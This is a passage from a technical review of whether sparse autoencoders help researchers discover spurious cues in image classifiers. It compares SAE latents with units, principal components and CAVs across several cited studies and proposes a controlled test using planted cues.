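The table covers two of the four combinations of bird and background and omits accuracy on landbirds over water. An intervention that made the classifier predict "waterbird" more often would also raise the values in the last column, but it would lower accuracy on that group. In addition, most training pictures with water show waterbirds, so a feature for webbed feet could appear only in the water set and be removed along with the background.

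### Workers and excavators

In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) trained SAEs as part of a study of false alarms on construction sites. Two vision-language models had to judge whether a worker stood dangerously close to an excavator. Zhou edited 355 scenes so that the same worker appeared near the machine, far from it or not at all. The answers of one model, Qwen2.5-VL, depended much more on whether a worker was present than on the worker's distance from the machine. It answered "hazard" for 84.8% of the near scenes, 76.1% of the far scenes and 11.0% of the scenes without a worker.

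The SAEs add little to this finding. Zhou trained them at five points in the network, with four times as many latents as the layer had activations, and used labels to find the latents that best indicated each property. Single latents detected the worker and the excavator fairly well, with AUCs of 0.857 and 0.826, but the best latent for near versus far had an AUC of 0.548, close to chance. Zhou did not change any latent, so these results show only what the model encodes. The evidence that the model relies on the cue comes from the edited images. The model gives too much weight to a worker and an excavator appearing together, but this cue is not spurious in the usual sense, because the hazard requires both.

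### How many of the cues are new?

A cue counts here as "rediscovered" if earlier work had reported it for the same class or dataset. It counts as "reachable in principle" if no such report has turned up but an older method has found or tested the same kind of cue elsewhere. It would count as "apparently new" if neither kind of evidence had turned up.

| Cue | Class or dataset | Placement | Reason |
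|---|---|---|---|
| graffiti | freight car | rediscovered | Neuhaus and colleagues found it with principal components |
| bird feeder | hummingbird | rediscovered | as above |
| land or water background | Waterbirds | rediscovered | the dataset was built around it |
| blond hair | CelebA | rediscovered | a labelled attribute in a standard test |
| chest drain | pneumothorax | rediscovered | known since at least 2018 |
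| writing in the picture | CLIP | rediscovered | demonstrated in 2021 |
| watermarks | ImageNet | rediscovered | heatmap clusters and channels had revealed them; no class tested with the SAE |
| hands | knife, mobile phone | reachable in principle | older methods found hands and arms for other classes |
| red or pink hue | melanoma | reachable in principle | older methods can detect and test colours |

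"Rediscovered" is a strong word for the cues in Waterbirds and CelebA, because those experiments used labels of the cue to pick the latents. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) calls both datasets classic demonstrations of shortcut learning. Four of the seven cues turned up in searches that did not start from the cue. Chen and colleagues found the graffiti and the bird feeder with a transcoder, and Dreyer and colleagues found the writing and the watermarks with an SAE. Chen and colleagues cite the agreement with Neuhaus and colleagues as support for their method.

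Older methods could find the hands because they are easy to see and have a definite location. Neuhaus and colleagues found a component for the hands that hold a king snake, and Kim and colleagues tested arms as a cue for dumbbells. Researchers have also extended concept relevance propagation to detectors, so they could use it to search a detector for a hand channel.

The red hue is the closest to a new discovery. Previous work on ISIC 2019 had dealt with band-aids, rulers and dark corners, and heatmaps would probably miss a hue that covers the whole picture. But concept relevance propagation had already picked out a channel for yellow in a network trained on the same collection, and it could reveal redness if someone noticed it among a channel's example images. TCAV could test redness with a set of red pictures, but someone would have had to think of redness first.

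The third group therefore has no named visual cue. Dreyer and colleagues report 57 correlations, some of which might belong there, but they show examples without checking each correlation against earlier lists, so nobody knows how many are new. The failures caused by ambiguous words are probably new compared with the older surveys, since a classifier with numbered classes can't confuse two meanings of a name. But a construction crane doesn't appear alongside the bird called a crane, so it isn't a spurious feature of the bird's class.

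### What changed besides the dictionary

The newer studies changed several things besides adding an SAE, so even a cue that no older method had reported would not prove that the SAE was the reason it was found.

The first is the network. Most of the older case reports are about convolutional networks such as VGG-16 and ResNet-50, while the SAE reports are about transformers, often CLIP. Stevens and colleagues found a latent for Brazil in their CLIP SAE that responded to the flag, views of Rio de Janeiro and the pavement pattern at Copacabana. In an SAE for DINOv2, the closest latent responded to the same pictures, but its strongest ImageNet examples were lamps. They found a similar contrast for crashes, which one CLIP latent detected in both photographs and cartoons. These examples are hand-picked, but they suggest that a latent for an abstract cue may exist because CLIP was trained on captions.

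Dreyer and colleagues kept the SAE at 30,000 latents and changed the CLIP model. The latents of the largest model matched over 20% more distinct concepts than those of a smaller one. So if a study with a larger vision encoder reports more spurious cues, the encoder could be the reason.

Older methods had also rarely been applied to these networks. Dreyer and colleagues note that methods such as concept relevance propagation and SemanticLens mostly worked on the channels of convolutional networks. There may be no older report about CLIP only because nobody had tried these methods on it.

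CLIP can reveal some cues without an SAE. SpLiCE, which uses words instead of learned latents, revealed a correlation between "woman" and "swimwear" in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images. This doesn't prove that a classifier relies on the correlation, but it would be a good starting point for a test. A fixed vocabulary can't contain every cue, so an SAE may still be better for cues that are hard to name.

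Labelling has also been automated. Dreyer and colleagues name their latents with a second CLIP model, and the chest X-ray study uses AI agents. This makes it practical to examine thousands of candidates, whereas workers judged five units per class for Salient ImageNet. Automatic labelling doesn't require an SAE, however, and SemanticLens had already used nearly the same method on ordinary channels. An automatic labeller can also introduce errors. If it associates feeders with hummingbirds, it might name a feeder latent "hummingbird", which would make the spurious feature look like a core one. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that spurious correlations may affect their labelling model.

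The image collections are larger and more varied too. The melanoma SAE was trained on three years of ISIC images, and Chen and colleagues combined three datasets to measure co-activation. A cue that is rare in one collection may be common in another, so any method might find more cues in these images. Neuhaus and colleagues had already used a large outside collection without an SAE.

The rankings also don't depend on the dictionary, since the contribution Rⱼ and the threshold of three standard deviations would work equally well for neurons or principal components. To credit the SAE with a discovery, researchers would need to change only the set of candidates, keep the network, pictures, labelling and ranking the same, and have people who don't know which cues to expect judge the results.

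## Measured comparisons of SAE latents with older units and directions

Most measurements of SAE latents concern ordinary concepts, such as objects and body parts, because people have already labelled these in large image datasets.

### Recovering labelled objects

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on ImageNet patch activations from the last layer of DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels. They then tested the latents on ADE20K, a collection of scenes with outlined objects. For each of 151 classes, they found the single latent that best predicted whether a patch belonged to the class.

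They scored each match by average precision, which is 1 if all the patches of the class rank above all the others. They scored k-means clusters, principal components and semi-NMF directions in the same way. Semi-NMF is similar to the factorisation in CRAFT but allows negative numbers in the directions. Purity, in the last column, is the share of a candidate's 16 strongest patches that have the same label.

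| Method | Active entries per patch | Mean average precision | Classes with average precision of at least 0.3 | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 1 | 0.031 | 4 | 0.795 |
| Principal components | 256 | 0.093 | 12 | 0.612 |
| Semi-NMF | 256 | 0.088 | 12 | 0.696 |
| SAE with an L1 penalty | 379 | 0.224 | 40 | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka top-k SAE | 64 | 0.389 | 87 | 0.788 |

A Matryoshka SAE learns to reconstruct the activations both from its first few latents alone and from larger sets of latents, which encourages the early latents to represent general features.

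The SAEs scored best on every measure except purity. K-means did well on purity because it divided the patches among 16,384 clusters. If the clusters were all the same size, a class covering 1% of the patches would need about 164 of them. Each could be pure and still contain only a tiny part of the class.

The advantage over principal components is harder to interpret. The best SAE latent for each class came from 16,384 candidates, compared with 256 for the best component. More importantly, Beattie and colleagues did not include the network's own units in the comparison. Principal components may be a weaker baseline than the units because they are a rotation of them, and randomly rotating a layer in network dissection reduced the number of matched concepts by 80%. However, that test used convolutional networks, so its result may not apply to DINOv3.

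The choice of network also made a large difference. With Perception Encoder, a vision-language model, the Matryoshka top-k recipe reached the threshold for only 14 classes instead of 87.

On photographs of fish, the latents reached the threshold for seven of ten body parts, and parts that covered more patches generally had better matches. This suggests that latents may match small or rare spurious cues poorly, such as a tag in the corner of a few photographs.

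Beattie and colleagues ranked latents without concept labels, by how well each separated two butterfly subspecies that mimic each other. Their score is 2 × |AUC − 0.5|, so a latent with an AUC of 0.95 scores 0.9. For each of three pairs, an expert recognised three to five of the top five latents as known differences between the subspecies. This is a promising way to search without a list of concepts, but a latent that detected a museum label found with only one subspecies would rank just as highly. The score also does not show whether any classifier relies on the latent.

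### When a match follows the surroundings

A latent can match a concept's labels because it detects something that usually accompanies the concept. Klotz and colleagues tested this with SAEs trained on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings of birds and everyday scenes. They counted a latent as active whenever its activation was above zero, and used the F1 score to measure how well it matched human labels. If a latent is active on 100 pictures, and 60 of them are among the 120 pictures labelled as showing striped bellies, its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is about 0.55.

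They also allowed up to three latents to match a concept together, which usually gave better scores. Then they used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, such as a solid or a striped belly. Their perturbation score is

(change in how often the added concept's latents are active) − (change in how often the removed concept's latents are active)

Suppose the latents for "striped" are active in 20% of the original pictures and 75% of the edited ones, while those for "solid" are active in 70% of the originals and 40% of the edited ones. The score is the change for "striped" minus the change for "solid", or 0.55 − (−0.30) = 0.85.

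Trained SAEs did much better than untrained ones on both the matching score and the perturbation score, and untrained SAEs had perturbation scores near zero. The monosemanticity score, a popular measure of how closely the images that activate a latent resemble each other, barely differed between trained and untrained SAEs.

Latents that matched the labels did not always respond to the right change. For top-k SAEs trained on CLIP embeddings of birds, matches improved as dictionaries grew to 2,048 latents, but the perturbation score peaked at much smaller sizes and then fell sharply. In the everyday scenes, the four top pictures for one latent matched to "sports ball" all showed tennis, but one had no visible ball. The latent seemed to represent the setting instead of the object, much as the CAV for "car" partly represented roads.

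Rare concepts were also a problem here. None of the four top pictures for "purple underparts" showed the trait, which very few birds in the collection have. The study had no raw-unit baseline, so it does not show whether a raw unit would have done better.

### Predicting activations from a description

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) used a measure that needs no concept labels. The researchers divided each picture into 16 squares and used a program to caption each square. A language model read the captions and activations for five pictures that strongly activated a latent and described what the latent responded to. It then used this description to predict the activations on ten other pictures, five that strongly activated the latent and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

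Across 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and dataset, the average description score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Shuffling the captions in one test reduced the score to about zero, so the descriptions contained useful information. Good reconstruction did not ensure good descriptions, since the combination that scored 0.02 still explained 95% of the variance in the activations. The description score did not correlate strongly with the monosemanticity score or with measures of the dictionary's structure.

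To check the method, 16 people described two latents, one for branches and one for water, and predicted their activations. The language model did better on both. Its scores for individual pictures had a correlation of 0.62 with people's scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87 based on only 14 pictures.

A latent could score low because the captions left out what it detected. The captioning program described textures, shapes and colours in separate squares, so a latent that consistently detected JPEG compression would probably score badly because no caption would mention it. A latent that detected a faint watermark could also score badly if the captioner overlooked the watermark, even though it is visible. The main comparison was between different SAEs and did not include the network's own units, so these scores also don't show whether SAEs make vision models easier to interpret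 than their units do.

### Dictionaries that stay partly random

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether an SAE needs to learn its directions to get good scores. They trained SAEs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, while keeping part of each dictionary random:

- With a frozen decoder, each latent keeps a random direction, but the encoder learns when to activate it.
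- With a frozen encoder, random weights largely determine when a latent activates, but its direction can change.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at least 0.8.

The table shows results for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent, where guessing would score 0.50. The editing score measures whether editing latents changes one fact, such as the country a city is in, without changing others.

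| SAE | Explained variance | Concept detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of latents were almost as accurate for the soft-frozen SAE (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores do not guarantee that an SAE has found the model's real features.

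The soft-frozen SAE's latents can still move substantially toward real features, though. If r is a latent's random starting direction and f is a real feature at right angles to it, the direction 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the restriction and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the feature. Two random directions in this layer of 2,304 units typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen decoder is a stricter test, and it did much worse on reconstruction and editing. It came close only on concept detection, where the choice of 73,728 latents makes a chance match more likely.

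A latent that happens to match a known cue may be enough to detect it, because researchers can use labels for the cue to find that latent. They have no such labels for an unknown cue, so good detection scores do not show that someone looking through the SAE's latents would notice it.

The evidence for vision models is more limited. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs on CLIP with completely random ones by looking at example images for latents with activation frequencies below 0.1%. Some of the trained latents in layers 3 and 9 had a clearer meaning, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The comparison used no interpretability score, but it covered the rarely active latents that a search for rare cues depends on.

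In an experiment with artificial features, they stored 3,200 features in 100 units and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. The features' frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but the top-k SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

If recovery had followed frequency exactly, the top-k SAE would have found features that occurred at least once in about 1,100 inputs, and the others would have found those that occurred at least once in about 35. The hummingbird's feeder, which appears in roughly one in 6,000 ImageNet training pictures, would have fallen below both limits. The bias towards frequent features probably carries over to ImageNet, but the limits themselves don't transfer directly, because real features differ in strength and occur together, and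 real layers have more units.

### Latents that change between training runs

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different latents because they start from different random weights. Li (2026) tested how this affects experiments that switch off a latent in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs that differed only in their starting weights, sampled 128 latents from each, and paired every sampled latent with its closest counterpart in the other four.

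Li then removed each latent and its counterpart separately, and compared the resulting changes in the vision model's output:

error = ‖change from counterpart − change from original‖² / ‖change from original‖²

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. For example, a counterpart that changes the output in the same direction but only half as much has an error of 0.25.

| Vision model and layer | Latents per SAE | Pairs that passed | Latents that passed in all four other SAEs |
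|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

No pair passed when the second SAE had a frozen random decoder, or when Li shuffled the counterparts among the trained latents. The SAEs had therefore learned something reproducible, although most latents in two settings did not have an equivalent in every other run. The frozen-decoder SAEs also left more variance unexplained, despite having at least twice as many active latents. This supports the view that learned directions matter in vision models, but it doesn't test interpretability.

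Li also tried to reproduce each latent's contribution with a weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE. This raised the number of passing pairs only from 304 to 345 out of 2,560 in layer 6 of DINOv2. Feature splitting therefore does not explain most of the failures, unless the other SAE spreads the same feature over several latents in a form that this method can't recover.

The lack of a latent for a spurious cue in one SAE is therefore weak evidence that the network does not encode the cue, so it helps to search several SAEs for candidates. A latent that recurs across SAEs is more trustworthy, but the classifier may still ignore the cue it represents, since Li measured changes in the vision model's output, not in class scores.

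Rare cues could be less stable than these figures suggest. Every latent in the main test was active on at least eight of 500 pictures (1.6%), far more often than a feeder appears in ImageNet. In layer 6 of DINOv2, the latents that recurred in all five SAEs explained more variance than any of 200 random sets of the same size. A rare cue explains little variance, so it may well appear in one run and not in the next.

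### When the latent exists but stays silent

An SAE can have a latent for a cue that does not activate on every image showing the cue. In a top-k SAE, this can happen when k other latents activate more strongly.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often SAE latents in language models, mainly GPT-2, stayed active when a text that activated them was paraphrased. They called this share the latent's sensitivity. Among latents active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, average sensitivity was 0.65 in SAEs with k = 32, 0.59 with k = 64 and 0.50 with k = 128. The number of latents in the dictionary made little difference.

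Latents become less reliable as k, the number allowed to be active, increases. Huang and colleagues explain that a larger k puts the cutoff in a crowded part of the ranking, where small changes in wording can reorder the latents. Among active latents, those closest to the cutoff disappeared 94.1% of the time, and those farthest above it disappeared 0.6% of the time.

Part of the decline could also come from which latents are counted. A latent that ranks 120th on a text and 140th on its paraphrase is inactive on both with k = 32, so it doesn't affect the sensitivity, but it counts as a failure with k = 128. One that ranks 20th and then 40th is a failure with k = 32 but a success with k = 128. Lower average sensitivity therefore doesn't mean that a smaller k would detect more cues.

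Some latents represent a particular word or phrase, so they should also respond to a change in wording. A rough equivalent of paraphrasing for pictures would be to photograph the same feeder from several angles, or move the same tag around a picture, and check whether the latent for that object stays active.

Counting the pictures on which a faint watermark's latent is active will probably underestimate how common the watermark is. The latent might be active when the picture shows a plain safe, but no longer be among the active latents when the picture also shows a person, furniture and a patterned wall. Ranking latents by average contribution to the class score would also place it below cues that are easier to detect. An inactive latent is therefore poor evidence that a picture lacks the cue.

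Huang and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a training term that keeps active latents ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. This raised the sensitivity of the rarer latents by 8.8 percentage points on new texts. They excluded latents active on less than 0.5% of inputs, so the size of the problem and the effect of the fix are unmeasured for cues as rare as the feeder.

### Fitting a CAV to raw activations or to latents

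When someone already suspects a cue, they can fit a CAV to the network's activations, or first pass the activations through an SAE and fit the CAV to the latents. In the second case, the result is a list of weights u, one for each latent. Multiplying it by the decoder matrix D turns it back into a direction in the original layer:

v = Du / ‖Du‖

The sensitivity of the output along v can then be compared with the sensitivity along an ordinary CAV.

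*Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) made this comparison for two systems that grade spoken English, one using a transcript and the other using both the transcript and the recording. The concepts included the speaker's first language, age and gender, which should not affect the grade, and proficiency level, which should.

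A linear classifier could separate the concepts more easily with the SAE. But the CAVs showed weaker effects on the grade after conversion back to the original layer, especially in layers with few units.

Easier separation is partly expected because the SAE gives the linear classifier behind the CAV more inputs. The weaker effects could mean that the SAE removed irrelevant influences from the CAV or that it diluted the relevant one. For example, suppose a tag latent has direction (1, 0), a latent for a grey background has direction (0, 1), and the class score depends only on the first unit. If tagged pictures often have grey backgrounds, the linear classifier might give both latents a weight of 1. The combined CAV, scaled to unit length, is then (0.71, 0.71), and the measured sensitivity falls from 1 to 0.71, although the image classifier relies on the tag as much as before.

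The mathematics is the same for images, so a CAV that separates pictures better may be a worse measure of how much the classifier relies on a concept. The size of the effect probably differs, however. Labroo and colleagues studied systems that predict a grade, and their concepts describe a whole speaker, while a tag occupies one corner of a picture. The layers they studied had between 20 and 2,048 units, and the result for the smallest layers has little bearing on a classifier whose last layer has 2,048 units.

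The closest evidence for images comes from Klotz and colleagues, who trained linear classifiers, the kind that define an ordinary CAV, on raw embeddings to detect the labelled bird attributes. The classifiers detected the attributes much better than the best latents did, even when the researchers used up to three latents per attribute. The comparison favours the classifiers because they learned from the labels, while the researchers used labels only to choose among the SAE's finished latents. It also measures only detection, not sensitivity. Still, someone who suspects a cue and has pictures of it would probably do better to fit a direction to the raw activations than to search for a matching latent.

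### A fair test on planted cues

Planted cues can directly test which method would help a person discover an unknown spurious feature, which scores for birds' bellies and household objects don't measure. A fair comparison could measure a classifier's reliance on a planted cue with Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score, the share of pictures that switch to the cue's class when the cue is added.

1. Train networks with different planted cues, such as a tag, a blurred background and a faint colour cast. Train control networks in which each cue appears equally often in every class.
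2. Calculate the spurious score of every network, and include moderate scores as well as very high and very low ones.
3. From the same layer and training pictures, extract raw units, principal components, the latents of several SAEs with different random starts, and the latents of an SAE with a frozen decoder.
4. Rank all the candidates by their contribution to the class score, and show people the same number from each method, with the same kind of example images and heatmaps.
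5. Ask people who don't know the cues to name anything suspicious, and count both the cues they find and their false alarms on the control networks.
6. Remove each candidate they name, and calculate the spurious score again.

A tag in 15% of one class's pictures appears in 1.5% of all pictures if there are ten equally large classes, but in only 0.015% if there are 1,000. The tag would be 100 times as common in the training data of an SAE trained on the ten-class dataset, so success there would be weak evidence that an SAE could find a similar cue in ImageNet. The experimenters should also vary how often the tag appears without its usual object, since this affects whether an SAE merges the tag and the object.

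To check for such merging in the last step, they should test after each removal whether the network still recognises horses in images that contain both a horse and a tag.

Suppose a network starts with a spurious score of 0.90. Removing the best SAE latent lowers the score to 0.20 and barely changes accuracy on tagged horses, while removing the best unit lowers the score only to 0.55 and reduces accuracy by five points. The SAE would have isolated the tag better. But if people spotted the tag as often in the unit's example images as in the latent's, the SAE would have made the cue easier to remove without making it easier to discover.
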